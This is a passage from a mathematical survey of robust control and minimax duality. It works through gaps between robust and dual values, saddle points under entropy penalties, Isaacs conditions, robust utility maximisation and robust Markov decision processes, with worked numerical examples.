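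If the controller plays ¼, ½ and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, the expected cost is at most 3/7 for every x. No other mixture does better. Suppose some mixture kept the expected cost below 3/7 for every x. Against x = 1, the cost is 1 unless y = 1, so y = 1 must have probability above 4/7. Against x = 0, the cost is 1 for any y above ½ and −1 for any y strictly between 0 and ½, so that lower range must have probability above 4/7 − 3/7 = 1/7. This leaves less than 2/7 for y from ½ up to but not including 1. As x approaches ½ from below, the cost tends to −1 for y in that range and to 1 for every other y, so the expected cost tends to a value above 1 − 2 × 2/7 = 3/7, which contradicts the assumption.

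The adversary can guarantee an expected cost of 1/3 by playing 0, ½ and 1 with equal probability, but no more. To get more than 1/3 against y = 1, it must choose x below ½ with probability above 1/3. The controller can then bring the expected cost to 1/3 or less by choosing y just below ½. The dual value is therefore 1/3. The robust value is 3/7, so the gap is 2/21.

The trouble comes from jumps in the cost, like the one at x = ½. Against y = 1, the cost is 1 for every x below ½ but 0 at ½ itself, so the adversary wants to be as close to ½ as possible without reaching it. Control problems have such jumps whenever the cost depends on crossing a line, such as the edge of a road. An adversary who reweights a fixed reference measure doesn't create this difficulty, because the expectation of a bounded cost varies continuously with the weights even if the cost has jumps.

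### The adversary's side is easy, the controller's is not

Because the expected cost is linear in Q and relative entropy is convex, the penalised objective is concave in Q whatever the system looks like. A limit on relative entropy also gives a compact set, in the weak sense that is enough for Sion's theorem. The reason is that entropy makes it expensive to pile probability onto rare events. If an event A has probability P(A) under the reference measure and the entropy limit is κ, then

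$$Q(A) \le \frac{\kappa + \ln 2}{\ln(1/P(A))}.$$

With a limit of 1, an adversary can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most about 12 per cent. As events become rarer, this bound falls to zero uniformly over the set of measures, as compactness requires here.

These arguments don't justify exchanging the moves if the controller's side isn't convex. Suppose a coin is fair under P and the controller must call heads or tails, with a loss of 1 for a wrong call and −1 for a correct one. The adversary may bias the coin, with a penalty of θ per unit of relative entropy. If the adversary moves second, the Donsker–Varadhan formula gives a robust value of θ ln cosh(1/θ), which is 0.43 at θ = 1. If it moves first, its best choice is to leave the coin fair, so the dual value is 0. The gap arises entirely because the controller has two isolated options, and it closes if the controller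 can toss a private coin to decide what to call.

In a dynamic problem the controller usually has a continuum of options, but the cost must still be convex in them, and whether it is depends on how the system responds. Suppose a state starts at 0 and moves at speed u² for one unit of time, and the cost is the squared distance between its final position and 1. The constant plans u = 1 and u = −1 both end at 1 and cost 0. Their average, u = 0, leaves the state at 0 and costs 1, so the cost is not convex in the plan. If the state moved at speed u instead, the average of two plans would produce the average of their final states, so any convex cost of the final state would be convex in the plan.

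Averaging two plans in a linear system averages the resulting states, but this fails for feedback rules. If the state x starts at 1 and moves at velocity −kx, where k is the feedback gain, then after one unit of time it is at 1 with a gain of 0 and at 0.14 with a gain of 2, an average of 0.57. The average gain, 1, brings it to 0.37. Convexity arguments for control problems therefore tend to use open-loop controls, which specify the action as a function of the noise.

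### A proof for linear diffusions

Delarue and Lavigne use open-loop controls in a game over a finite horizon T. The state follows

$$dX_t = (a_t + b_tX_t + c_tu_t)\,dt + (\nu_t + \sigma_tu_t)\,dW_t,$$

where the coefficients are bounded and may themselves be random. The running cost is strongly convex in the control, meaning that it curves upward at least as much as some fixed parabola. The final cost must be convex in the final state and concave in the adversary's weights. An ordinary expected cost is linear in the weights, but the theorem also allows costs that depend on the whole distribution of the final state, such as its variance.

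The adversary, Nature, chooses a density process q that starts at 1 and follows

$$dq_t = q_tY_t\,dt + q_th_t\cdot dW_t.$$

If Y is zero, q is the running density of Q with respect to P and h is the push from Girsanov's theorem. A nonzero Y lets the total weight drift away from 1, which works like a discount rate. Nature pays the entropy cost

$$S(q) = \mathbb{E}_P\left[\int_0^T q_t\,f^*(Y_t,h_t)\,dt\right]$$

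for a strongly convex function f\*. With Y = 0 and f\* = (θ/2)|h|², this is θ times the relative entropy of Q.

The equation for q is awkward because it multiplies q by h. When two densities are averaged, the new push is an average of their pushes weighted by the densities. Delarue and Lavigne therefore describe Nature's choice by q and the products qY and qh. The equation is linear in these variables, and the cost rate, which becomes θ|qh|²/(2q) in the ordinary case, is convex in q and qh together. The push itself would have been a poor choice of variable because, if an adversary shifts a Gaussian noise term by h, the expected cost can rise and fall with h much as the cost does with the noise, even though the expected cost is linear in Q.

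Next, they restrict both players. Nature must keep S(q) below a limit c₁, and the controller must keep S\*(u) below a limit c₂, where

$$S^*(u) = \sup_q\left\{\mathbb{E}_P\left[\int_0^T q_t|u_t|^2\,dt\right] - \gamma S(q)\right\}$$

for a suitable constant γ. This measures how much control effort Nature can make the controller spend, on average, after a charge for entropy. In the ordinary case, as *Robust mean-field games under entropy-based uncertainty* points out, keeping it finite amounts to requiring an exponential moment of the total squared control. The two restricted sets are convex and weakly compact.

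Sion's theorem applies directly if the control is also bounded by some number k, which keeps the tails of the final cost thin enough for the objective to be upper semicontinuous in q. This gives a saddle point for each k, and a limit argument then removes the bound. The new variables allow q to reach zero, where h is no longer defined, but Delarue and Lavigne show that this cannot happen at a saddle point. If q reached zero with positive probability, Nature could mix in a small amount of a baseline density, and its gain per unit mixed in would grow without bound as the amount shrank.

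The limits c₁ and c₂ still have to be removed. At a saddle point, the controller does no worse than with zero control, and Nature does no worse than with the baseline density, which in the ordinary case means leaving P unchanged. Delarue and Lavigne use these two inequalities to derive bounds on S(q) and S\*(u) that do not depend on c₁ or c₂. If the limits are larger than these bounds, the saddle point lies strictly inside both sets. Each player's problem is convex, so a choice that satisfies the first-order conditions inside the set is also the best choice without any limit. The saddle point is therefore still a saddle point when the limits are removed, and Delarue and Lavigne prove that it is the only one.

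### What the proof leaves out

Requiring a linear state equation excludes most systems that engineers would call nonlinear, such as a pendulum, whose acceleration depends on the sine of its angle. Requiring a convex cost also excludes many tasks with linear dynamics. For example, if a vehicle can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the average of the two plans may run into it.

The volatility may depend on the control but not on the state. If the noise grew in proportion to the state, the state's tails would be too heavy for a finite exponential moment, and Nature could inflate the expected cost with little entropy. The theorem allows the final cost to grow like the square of the state only if the control does not affect the noise. A related condition then requires the horizon, the noise and the growth of the cost to be small compared with the coefficient on the entropy penalty.

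This last condition can be much stricter than necessary. For example, suppose dX = u dt + dW, with a running cost of ½u², a final cost of ½X² and θ = 3. The theorem covers only horizons shorter than 0.75, but the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman–Isaacs equation has an explicit solution for every horizon, with a gain of 1/(1 + ⅔(T − t)) at time t, and this solution gives a saddle point. The condition is so strict because the proof applies it to the uncontrolled path, although the actual controller pushes the state toward zero. More generally, the two values may still be equal in a game that violates the theorem's hypotheses.

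The saddle point can also exist without the reduction to a risk-sensitive problem. Delarue and Lavigne obtain a unique saddle point in an example with an investor who pays quadratic trading costs. They cannot justify the usual exponential formula for its value, however, because they lack a strong enough exponential moment.

### Investors who don't trust their model

Mathematical finance has a parallel theory. An investor with initial capital x trades until time T and wants to maximise the expected utility U of final wealth in the worst case over a set 𝒬 of market models:

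$$\max_{g}\ \min_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[U(g)].$$

Here g ranges over the wealths that trading can produce from x. The investor's side is convex because wealth is linear in the trading strategy and utility is concave. The set of models is harder to handle.

*Duality Theory for Robust Utility Maximisation* (Bartl, Kupper and Neufeld, 2021) studies investors who are uncertain about the volatility of prices as well as their drift. Since a price path determines its own volatility, no single reference measure P covers all of their models, so several standard tools are unavailable. The models can't all be represented by densities with respect to P, which could then be averaged or taken to a limit. A random variable defined only up to events of probability zero has no clear meaning, because an event with probability zero under one model may have probability one under another. The usual method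 for finding an optimal strategy, which averages nearly optimal strategies until they converge almost surely, works under only one measure at a time.

Bartl and colleagues replace densities with a pairing between probability measures and bounded continuous functions. Let 𝒟 be the set of pricing measures R, under which no attainable wealth costs more than the capital behind it. They charge the investor a price y for wealth, and apply Sion's theorem to

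$$\sup_{g}\ \min_{Q\in\mathcal{Q},\,R\in\mathcal{D}}\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[U(g)] - y\,\mathbb{E}_R[g]\right\},$$

where g is now any non-negative, bounded, continuous function of the price path. The objective is concave in g and linear in the two measures, and they assume that 𝒬 and 𝒟 are convex and compact. Continuity of g now matters, because without a reference measure a jump in g can make its expectation jump as the measures converge. Exchanging the order lets the investor maximise separately on each path, which turns the problem into a minimisation over pairs of measures. Minimising over y as well recovers the original value, and it follows that the investor and the adversary can move in either order.

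Bartl and colleagues verify these assumptions when the drift and squared volatility of prices stay within a convex compact set and the volatility stays away from zero in every direction. The second requirement makes every model a complete market, in which trading can reproduce any payoff. The values are then equal for utilities bounded from below. To obtain an optimal wealth, they also use medial limits, a generalised kind of limit that works under all the measures at once. The usual axioms of set theory together with Martin's axiom guarantee that medial limits exist. They also use medial limits to prove that the values are equal for logarithmic utility, which is unbounded from below.

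In the opposite case there is a reference measure P, but the set of models is not compact. Backhoff Veraguas and Fontbona (2018) give an example in *Robust utility maximization without model compactness*. An investor knows only that some unbounded quantity h, such as a final stock price, has a mean of at least A. Conditioning P on the event that h exceeds nA gives a model in this set for every n. As n grows, these models put all their probability on ever rarer events, and their densities converge to zero, which isn't the density of any probability measure.

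Since Sion's theorem needs only one compact set, compactness can come from the investor's side. Backhoff Veraguas and Fontbona build a function space adapted to the utility and the market, and show that the utilities of all attainable wealths form a weakly compact set in it. From this they derive that both orders of play have the same value and that an optimal wealth exists. The conditions include restrictions on the growth of the utility function and a set of models that is closed in a suitable weak sense.

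A case that can be solved by hand shows the result at work. Let the market be complete, with P as its pricing measure, and let U(g) = 2√g. Suppose h has mean 0 and variance 1 under P and is never below −1, and the investor, who has capital 1, believes only that its true mean is at least ½. Against a model with density Z, the best wealth is Z²/E_P[Z²], with expected utility 2√E_P[Z²]. The adversary therefore wants the density with the smallest mean square, which is Z\* = 1 + ½h, with a mean square of 1.25. The investor's best response is

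$$g^* = 0.8\left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}h\right)^2.$$

Under any model Q in the set, g\* has an expected utility of 2√0.8 × (1 + ½E_Q[h]), which is at least 2.236 because E_Q[h] is at least ½. So g\* and Z\* form a saddle point even though the set of models isn't compact. Holding cash gives a utility of 2.

### Equal values, a worst measure and a saddle point

A duality theorem shows that the two values are equal, but this does not imply that any measure or policy attains them. If the pump's controller has only one policy and the adversary may choose any failure probability strictly below 0.2, both values are 20 and no measure attains them.

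The existence of a least favourable measure doesn't imply equal values either. In the coin game with an entropy price, the fair coin attains the dual value of 0, but a controller who must make a definite call faces a robust value of 0.43 at θ = 1, so assuming a fair coin doesn't protect that controller from an adversary who moves second.

A saddle point exists exactly when the two values are equal, some measure attains the dual value and some policy attains the robust value. Delarue and Lavigne prove all three. Backhoff Veraguas and Fontbona prove equal values and an optimal wealth in general markets, but obtain a worst-case measure only when their function space is reflexive, a property that makes bounded sets of densities weakly compact. Complete markets with suitable utilities have this property, but Backhoff Veraguas and Fontbona also show that most incomplete markets lack it, however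 well-behaved the utility. Their proof therefore does not work in those markets, though a saddle point may still exist.

### Getting the policy back

Suppose the values are equal, Q\* is least favourable and π̂ is a robust policy. Then

$$J(\hat\pi,Q^*) \le \max_Q J(\hat\pi,Q) = \min_\pi J(\pi,Q^*).$$

The inequality holds because Q\* is one of the measures on the right, and the equality means that the two values agree. So π̂ is a best response to Q\*. If Q\* has only one best response, a designer who knows that a robust policy exists can find it by solving an ordinary control problem under Q\*. If Q\* has several, some of them may be badly exploitable. For example, "always heads" is a best response to a fair coin, but an opponent who can choose the side can exploit it.

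Strict convexity makes the best response unique. In Delarue and Lavigne's game it comes from the running cost, and in the investor's problem it comes from the strict concavity of the square root. A designer could also add it. In matching pennies, where the controller calls heads with probability p, a small penalty of ε(2p − 1)² for departing from an even mixture makes p = ½ the only best response to a fair coin.

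But a unique best response can still be fragile. If the coin shows heads with probability q, the best response to it in the modified game satisfies

$$2p - 1 = \frac{2q-1}{2\varepsilon},$$

as long as the right side lies between −1 and 1. At ε = 0.01, a learner who estimates the probability of heads as 0.51 instead of 0.50 will always call heads, which has a worst-case cost of 1.01 when the robust policy costs 0. The error in the policy is the error in the measure multiplied by 1/(2ε). An approximate least favourable measure is therefore of little use for finding the policy unless the controller's cost has substantial curvature.

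Uniqueness in Delarue and Lavigne's theorem also applies to the open-loop plan, which gives the action as a function of the noise. Many feedback rules can produce the same plan. In the linear-quadratic example, the robust rule and the best response to Q\* do so until something other than the noise moves the state.

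## Does it matter whether the adversary can react?

A player following an open-loop plan cannot respond when an opponent changes the state. In a game played over time, the robust and dual values therefore depend on what each player can see as well as on convexity.

### Plans, feedback and strategies

*Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (Li, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) gives an example that works as a chase along a line. The controller and the adversary start at the same point, and each can move forward at any speed from 0 to 1 unit per minute. The controller's loss is the square of the distance between them after three minutes. If the controller fixes its plan first, the adversary either stands still or runs at full speed, whichever leaves it further away. The controller's best plan is then to move at half speed, which leaves them 1.5 units apart, so the robust value is 2.25. If the adversary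 fixes its plan first, the controller can copy it and lose nothing, so the dual value is 0.

If the controller can watch both positions, it can stay next to the adversary, and the robust value falls to 0. Staying next to the adversary is a feedback strategy, a rule that picks the action from the path of the state so far.

An Elliott–Kalton strategy maps the opponent's control to a reply, which at any moment may depend only on what the opponent has done up to and including that moment. The player who replies has the advantage, although Bayraktar and Yao (2011), in *On Zero-Sum Stochastic Differential Games*, say that the player who chooses a plain control has "priority". Possamaï, Touzi and Zhang (2018), in *Zero-sum path-dependent stochastic differential games in weak formulation*, object that opponents rarely reveal their controls to each other. The asymmetry between control and strategy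 also makes a saddle point hard to define.

A player who moves second against an open-loop plan has an even larger advantage, because that player also knows the opponent's future actions. Li and colleagues point out that the interval between the open-loop values therefore contains the interval between the Elliott–Kalton values.

The open-loop gap remains even with noise. Possamaï and colleagues analyse a version of the chase in which speeds range from −1 to 1 and each position is subject to independent Brownian noise. Over three units of time, the open-loop robust value is at least 9 and the dual value is at most 6. With feedback, the game has a saddle point at which the controller always moves towards the adversary, the adversary always moves away, and the expected cost is 6.

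### The Isaacs condition

Let the controller choose an action a and the adversary an action b at each moment. Write f for the drift of the state, σ for its volatility and c for the cost rate, all of which may depend on both actions. Over a short time, the players' actions affect the value through

$$h(x,p,M;a,b) = c(x,a,b) + p\cdot f(x,a,b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{tr}\left(\sigma\sigma^\top(x,a,b)\,M\right),$$

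where p and M stand for the first and second derivatives of the value function. The upper and lower Isaacs equations differ only in who moves first within the moment:

$$-\partial_t V^+ = \min_a\max_b h(x,\nabla V^+,\nabla^2V^+;a,b), \qquad -\partial_t V^- = \max_b\min_a h(x,\nabla V^-,\nabla^2V^-;a,b).$$

Both solutions equal the final cost at time T. Under the Isaacs condition, the min-max and the max-min of h are equal for all x, p and M, so the two equations are the same. If that equation has only one solution, V⁺ = V⁻.

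Wendell Fleming and Panagiotis Souganidis proved in 1989 that V⁺ is the value when the adversary uses an Elliott–Kalton strategy against the controller's open-loop control, and V⁻ is the value when the roles are reversed. Later authors obtained a common value under the Isaacs condition when both players use simple feedback rules or both react with a short delay. The condition does not guarantee a common value when the players cannot react. In the chase, for example, the condition holds because a and b appear in separate terms of h, but the open-loop values are still 2.25 and 0.

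In one game that fails the condition, the controller chooses a and the adversary chooses b, both in [0, 1], and the controller loses (a − b)² per unit of time. If the controller moves first in each moment, its best choice is a = ½, and the adversary replies with 0 or 1, for a loss of ¼ per unit of time. If the adversary moves first, the controller matches b and loses nothing. Over one unit of time, the robust value is therefore ¼ and the dual value is 0. Watching the state doesn't help, because each player needs to know the other's current action.

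An adversary who mixes equally between 0 and 1 closes the gap. The expected cost is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}a^2+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2 = \left(a-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2+\tfrac{1}{4},$$

so the controller pays at least ¼ whatever it does. The adversary has to keep redrawing, and the controller must not see a draw before it acts. The controller has no need to mix, since its cost is convex in a. *Value Function of Differential Games without Isaacs Conditions* (2012) proves for deterministic games in general that a suitable kind of randomisation makes the upper and lower values coincide, and *Value in mixed strategies for zero-sum stochastic differential games without Isaacs condition* (2014) treats games with noise.

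### An adversary who pushes the noise

With an entropy price θ, the adversary's action is the push h from Girsanov's theorem. If the control does not affect the volatility, the expression inside the Isaacs equation is

$$\left[c(x,a)+\nabla V\cdot f(x,a)\right]+\left[\nabla V\cdot\sigma(x)h-\tfrac{\theta}{2}|h|^2\right]+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{tr}\left(\sigma\sigma^\top(x)\nabla^2V\right).$$

The controller minimises the first bracket and the adversary maximises the second, and neither choice affects the other. So the Isaacs condition holds for any c and f, provided the minimum exists.

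If the volatility depends on a, the term ∇V·σ(x, a)h contains both players' choices, so the best choice of each can depend on the other's. Suppose a trader must always be either one unit short (a = 1) or one unit long (a = −1) in an asset whose price follows a Brownian motion under P. The trader can switch sides at any moment, and the accumulated loss follows dX = a dW. If the adversary sees the trader's side before choosing the drift h, it sets h = a/θ, which moves the price against the trader, and the game's value over one unit of time is 1/(2θ), net of the entropy penalty. If the trader sees the drift first, it takes the profitable side, so the adversary's best drift is zero and the value is 0.

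This gap arises because the trader can only hold −1 or 1. If it could hold any position between them, it would hold nothing, and both values would be 0. Hansen and colleagues give a similar condition that is sufficient for the two values to be equal in games where the control does affect the volatility. The controls must form a compact set in a linear space, and the controller's best replies to each push must form a convex set. The trader's best replies to a push of zero are not a convex set, because they include −1 and 1 but no position in between.

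### An adversary with no stake in the outcome

Sîrbu (2014), in *A note on the strong formulation of stochastic control problems*, argues that control under model uncertainty differs from a zero-sum game. Nature gains nothing when the controller loses, so there is no reason to suppose that it watches the state and plans a response. Sîrbu instead treats the uncertain model parameter as an open-loop process that may vary over time in any way and "just happens" to be adverse. This process may depend on the noise so far and on any other information, as long as the future noise stays unpredictable.

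The controller observes only the path of the state up to the present, not the noise or nature's parameter. It changes its action only finitely many times, at moments that the path determines, so the state equation has a solution for every choice nature makes.

Sîrbu proves that the robust value of this problem equals that of the game in which an adversary with a stake in the outcome also uses feedback strategies. His controller maximises a reward, so he calls this value the lower value of the game. For a controller who minimises a cost, it is the upper value V⁺.

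Nature can do at least as much damage as a reacting adversary. Once the controller's policy is fixed, any feedback response produces a particular process as the game unfolds, and nature could have chosen that process directly. For the converse, Sîrbu considers all the functions of time and state that the controller can guarantee against every open-loop process, and shows that the best guarantee is no worse than the solution of the Isaacs equation. Nature's extra information doesn't help it because the most damaging parameter at any moment depends only on the time, the state and the controller's current action.

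The theorem needs no Isaacs condition, because it compares two robust values and doesn't require either to equal the dual value. In the game with cost (a − b)², the robust value is ¼ with either kind of adversary, while the dual value is still 0. Sîrbu also explains why the controller should not have an Elliott–Kalton strategy. With one, the controller would see nature's parameter before acting, even though the parameter is supposed to be unknown. In this game, the cost would then fall from ¼ to 0.

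The controller needs to see the whole state, which in the chase includes the adversary's position. If the controller cannot see that position, its worst case returns to 2.25.

### Committing at time zero or choosing again

Hansen and colleagues state that under the Isaacs condition, two players who commit to their plans at time zero reach the same outcome as two players who choose afresh at each moment. They cite Fleming and Souganidis, but in that theorem one player reacts to the other. When both players commit to open-loop plans, the Isaacs condition is not enough to guarantee the same outcome, as the chase shows. The same is true when the adversary chooses a probability measure subject to an entropy penalty.

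A modified version of the trader's problem shows this. The trader must build its position during the first hour and hold it during the second, and the price moves only during the second. A large fee rules out any position other than one unit long or short. The position is now part of the state, so the control no longer affects the volatility and the Isaacs condition holds. An adversary who sees the position pushes against it and gains 1/(2θ), regardless of who moves first within each moment. But an adversary who commits to a measure before the trader picks a side gains nothing, because the trader will pick the side that the measure favours.

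| Game | Isaacs condition | Robust and dual values with open-loop plans | Upper and lower values with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chase | holds | 2.25 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Cost (a − b)² | fails | 1/4 and 0 | 1/4 and 0 |
| Trader who can switch | fails | 1/(2θ) and 0 | 1/(2θ) and 0 |
| Trader who must hold | holds | 1/(2θ) and 0 | 1/(2θ) and 1/(2θ) |

Feedback closes the gap between the min-max and max-min values, which favours the controller in the chase but the adversary when the trader must hold a position. That trader's robust policy still has a Bayesian interpretation, because holding either side is optimal under P, with an expected cost of zero. But the minimum and maximum cannot be exchanged over open-loop plans, since no measure fixed in advance can force the trader's cost up to its robust value of 1/(2θ). In the linear-quadratic problems of the earlier sections, convexity guarantees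 that they can be exchanged, which the Isaacs condition alone does not.

Open-loop plans are also time-inconsistent, meaning the best plan at the start may not be best later. Suppose the controller in the chase follows its half-speed plan while the adversary stands still. After two minutes the controller is at 1, and the adversary is at 0 and can get no further than 1 in the time left. A controller that plans again at this point will stop, which limits its worst-case cost to 1. Continuing at half speed could still cost 2.25. The Isaacs equation avoids this problem because it solves the feedback game one moment at a time.

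### The dispute over entropy limits

A hard limit on total relative entropy raises a separate question of consistency, which is what the adversary may change if it chooses again partway through. The economists Zengjing Chen, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider raised this as an objection to robust control.

Suppose the limit on total entropy is 0.1, and a market crash on Monday has a probability of 0.05 under P. Lowering that probability to 0.001 uses 0.046 of the limit and leaves 0.054. Total entropy weights any distortion after a crash by the crash's new probability, so the adversary can distort Tuesday's probabilities after a crash by 0.054/0.001, or about 54 units. Making a one-in-a-billion event certain takes only 21. This choice helps the adversary little on Sunday, because a crash almost never happens under its own measure. But if Monday brings a crash and the adversary may choose again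 from the original set, with only Tuesday in mind, it will pick a measure of this kind, so a set that seemed small on Sunday hardly limits how far it can distort Tuesday's probabilities.

Hansen and Sargent (2001) reply in *Time Inconsistency of Robust Control?* that the adversary should not be able to revise the probabilities of events that have already happened. They add a state variable, continuation entropy, which records how much of the entropy limit remains. On Sunday the adversary allocates an amount of entropy to each possible outcome of Monday, and on Monday night it has only the amount it allocated to the outcome that occurred. With this variable, dynamic programming can solve the constrained problem. The game with a fixed penalty per unit of entropy doesn't need the variable and is time-consistent by construction.

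The critics object that the inherited amount depends on an earlier optimisation, and so on outcomes that never occurred. They suggest enlarging the original set until it is rectangular, meaning that it limits the distortion separately at each date and in each state. Hansen and colleagues answer that the enlargement would be immense because, as in the crash example, the total limit places almost no bound on what can follow an unlikely event. Someone would also have to choose the separate limits. An error in a coefficient of the dynamics, for instance, causes distortions that grow with the state, so the limits would have to vary with the state. In *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* (2022), Hansen and Sargent still maintain that the enlargement can make the decision problem degenerate once that problem includes concerns about misspecification.

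Hansen and Sargent concede that their approach requires commitment to the inherited amount of entropy. They reply that a rectangular set requires commitment to its limits, and that neither theory explains where such a commitment comes from. This matters less to a designer who only needs a control rule than to an economist who wants to describe a person's preferences, because the designer can fix the entropy penalty coefficient and solve the same Bellman equation at every date.

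Timing has further consequences when the controller cannot see part of the state. In *Robust estimation and control under commitment* (2005), Hansen and Sargent have the adversary choose the whole density process at time zero. In *Recursive robust estimation and control without commitment*, they replace this single adversary with a sequence of adversaries, each of whom can also distort the controller's current beliefs about the hidden state.

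### Indifferent environments and attackers

A robot's surroundings do not adapt to its policy, but by Sîrbu's theorem this does not improve the robot's guarantee if the unknown parameters can vary freely. In the game with cost (a − b)², if repeated flips of a fair coin set b to 0 or 1, every controller incurs an average cost of at least ¼, even though the flips do not depend on its policy. Surroundings that do not adapt help only when the designer can therefore rule out some of the ways the parameters might vary. If b is constant and affects the robot's velocity, the robot can soon infer b from the state and match it, with almost no further cost. This may be true of an unknown but constant friction coefficient, but not of wind, which comes in gusts.

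An attacker who studies the deployed policy moves second, so the robust value is the relevant one. If the policy is deterministic and the attacker can predict the state, the attacker can plan the disturbances in advance and doesn't need to react. If there is noise, the disturbances have to depend on it, and the practical way to track it is to watch the state.

Live observation matters more when the policy randomises. Suppose the trader who must hold a position chooses between long and short by a private coin toss. An attacker who knows the odds but cannot see or influence the toss gains nothing by pushing the price, while one who can see the position gains 1/(2θ). Training under the least favourable measure, which for this trader is P itself, would not reveal this difference between the attackers.

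## What happens when the adversary's set is not convex?

The minimax theorems so far let the adversary choose any mixture of the measures available to it. In practice, the uncertainty is often over a finite list of possibilities instead. A robot may be carrying one of two tools, or an engineer may have three candidate models and no reason to believe in a mixture of them.

For a fixed policy, leaving out the mixtures makes no difference. If Q gives weight w to Q₁ and 1 − w to Q₂, the expected cost under Q is the weighted average of the two expected costs, which cannot exceed the larger one. Write conv 𝒬 for the convex hull of 𝒬, the set of all mixtures of its members. Then

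$$\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\mathbb{E}_Q[C(\pi)] = \max_{Q\in\mathrm{conv}\,\mathcal{Q}}\mathbb{E}_Q[C(\pi)].$$

This holds for every policy, so the two problems have the same robust value and the same robust policies.

The dual value can change. A controller who knows that Q₁ is true can tailor its policy to Q₁, but a controller who faces a mixture needs one policy for both measures. Mixing can therefore help an adversary who moves first:

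$$\text{dual}(\mathcal{Q})\ \le\ \text{dual}(\mathrm{conv}\,\mathcal{Q})\ \le\ \text{robust}(\mathrm{conv}\,\mathcal{Q})\ =\ \text{robust}(\mathcal{Q}).$$

If a minimax theorem applies to the convex hull, the second inequality is an equality, and the whole gap arises because the adversary's set lacks some mixtures of its measures. This happened in matching pennies with a controller who randomises, where letting the adversary toss a fair coin raised the dual value from −1 to the robust value, 0.

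### What survives and what is lost

When a designer solves the robust problem, the resulting policy's worst-case loss is an upper bound on its loss under every model on the list, whether or not the list is convex.

However, 𝒬 may not contain a least favourable model. If there is a gap between the minimax and maximin values, the robust policy is not optimal for any measure in 𝒬 that is its worst case, since such a pair would be a saddle point. Interpreting the policy as Bayes-optimal then requires a mixture of models in 𝒬, which amounts to a prior belief about which model is true. The robust policy is sensible when the model is unknown, even though it may be far from optimal for every individual model in 𝒬.

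A duality gap also weakens the usual check on a numerical solution. By weak duality, the robust value lies between the cost of the best response to any measure and the worst-case cost of any policy, so if these two bounds are nearly equal, the policy is close to optimal. If the designer only uses measures from a non-convex 𝒬, the bounds always differ by at least the duality gap. A mixture of measures from 𝒬 can give a lower bound that removes this difference, and the bound is also valid for the original adversary because the convex hull of 𝒬 has the same robust value.

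All of this depends on the objective being linear in Q. With an entropy penalty, replacing the adversary's set with its convex hull can change the robust value itself. Suppose a coin is fair under P, the adversary must make it land either always heads or always tails, and the controller's loss is zero either way. Each choice has a relative entropy of ln 2, so the adversary's best result is −θ ln 2. The hull also contains P, which has no entropy penalty, so the adversary's best result over the hull is 0.

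*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that expected rewards can also be nonlinear in the adversary's choice when both the rewards and the transition probabilities are unknown. For example, consider an agent that makes one move, to state 1 or state 2. Under model A, it always reaches state 1 and earns 0, but it would earn −1 if it reached state 2. Model B swaps the two states, so the agent again earns 0. Averaging the two models' transition probabilities and rewards gives each state a probability of ½ and a reward of −½, so the agent earns −½, which is worse than under either model. If the adversary instead tossed a coin to choose between the models, the agent would still earn 0.

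### Two kernels and an agent that learns

The choice of what to average also matters when the rewards are known. Grand-Clément illustrates this with a robust Markov decision process that has only two transition kernels. An agent in state s₀ chooses between actions a₁ and a₂. One action leads to a good state, G, and the other to a bad state, B, and the agent returns to s₀ from either. Each visit to G gives a reward of 1. At the start, the adversary sets a number p to 0 or 1, and the agent doesn't know which. If p = 1, a₁ leads to G and a₂ to B, and if p = 0 it is the other way round.

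Grand-Clément gives the returns as formulas in the discount factor, the number by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that always reaches G earns

$$0.9+0.9^3+0.9^5+\dots = \frac{0.9}{1-0.81} = 4.737.$$

A stationary policy uses the same action probabilities on every visit to a state. If it chooses a₁ with probability x, the adversary can limit its payoff to 4.737 times the smaller of x and 1 − x. The best choice is x = ½, which guarantees 2.368.

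An agent with a memory can do much better. It chooses at random on the first visit and sees whether it lands in G or B, which reveals p. From then on it always takes the right action. Whichever p the adversary picked, its return is 0.45 from the first guess plus 3.837 from all later visits, for a total of 4.287. This is the robust value, since no policy can guarantee more. The agent has to make its first choice without knowing p, and for one of the two values of p that choice is wrong with probability at least ½.

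If the adversary must announce p first, the agent always reaches G, and the dual value is 4.737. This is higher than the robust value because the agent maximises a return. The gap of 0.45 is the expected loss from one uninformed guess.

### Mixing kernels or mixing whole histories

One way to make the adversary's set convex is to allow every kernel between the two, with p anywhere from 0 to 1. At p = ½, both actions lead to G half of the time, so the agent's observations don't help it and every policy earns 2.368. The robust and dual values are then both 2.368, which closes the gap but lowers the agent's guarantee from 4.287.

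An adversary who flips a fair coin at every visit to set p to 0 or 1 has the same effect. Grand-Clément proves that when the kernel is redrawn independently at each step and the agent doesn't see the draws, the return depends only on the average kernel.

The learner's return for a p between 0 and 1 shows what goes wrong. With probability p, the first transition suggests that a₁ is the right action, and a₁ then leads to G with probability p on each later visit. With probability 1 − p, it suggests a₂, which then leads to G with probability 1 − p. The return is therefore

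$$0.45 + 3.837\left(p^2+(1-p)^2\right).$$

This is 4.287 at both ends, 3.596 at p = 0.9 and 2.368 at p = ½. The curve dips in the middle, so the worst case over the interval is lower than over its endpoints alone.

The convex-hull argument still holds, but it applies to laws of whole paths, in which the return is linear. A path's probability is a product with one transition probability for each step, so averaging two kernels does not average the path laws they produce. For example, if an agent chooses a₁ on its first two visits, the averaged kernel leads it to G both times with probability ¼, while tossing a coin once to choose between p = 0 and p = 1 does so with probability ½.

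To mix path laws, let the adversary toss a coin once, before the agent starts, and keep the resulting p forever. If p = 1 has probability w, an agent that knows w but not the outcome can earn at most

$$0.9\max(w,1-w)+3.837.$$

The adversary does best with w = ½, which lowers this to 4.287. The learner described above earns 4.287 for every w. That learner and the fair toss form a saddle point, so mixing this way closes the gap without lowering the agent's guarantee.

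| What the adversary may choose | Guarantee of the even mixture | Guarantee of the learner | Robust value | Dual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 or p = 1, fixed | 2.368 | 4.287 | 4.287 | 4.737 |
| Any p from 0 to 1, fixed | 2.368 | 2.368 | 2.368 | 2.368 |
| The odds of one initial toss between p = 0 and p = 1 | 2.368 | 4.287 | 4.287 | 4.287 |

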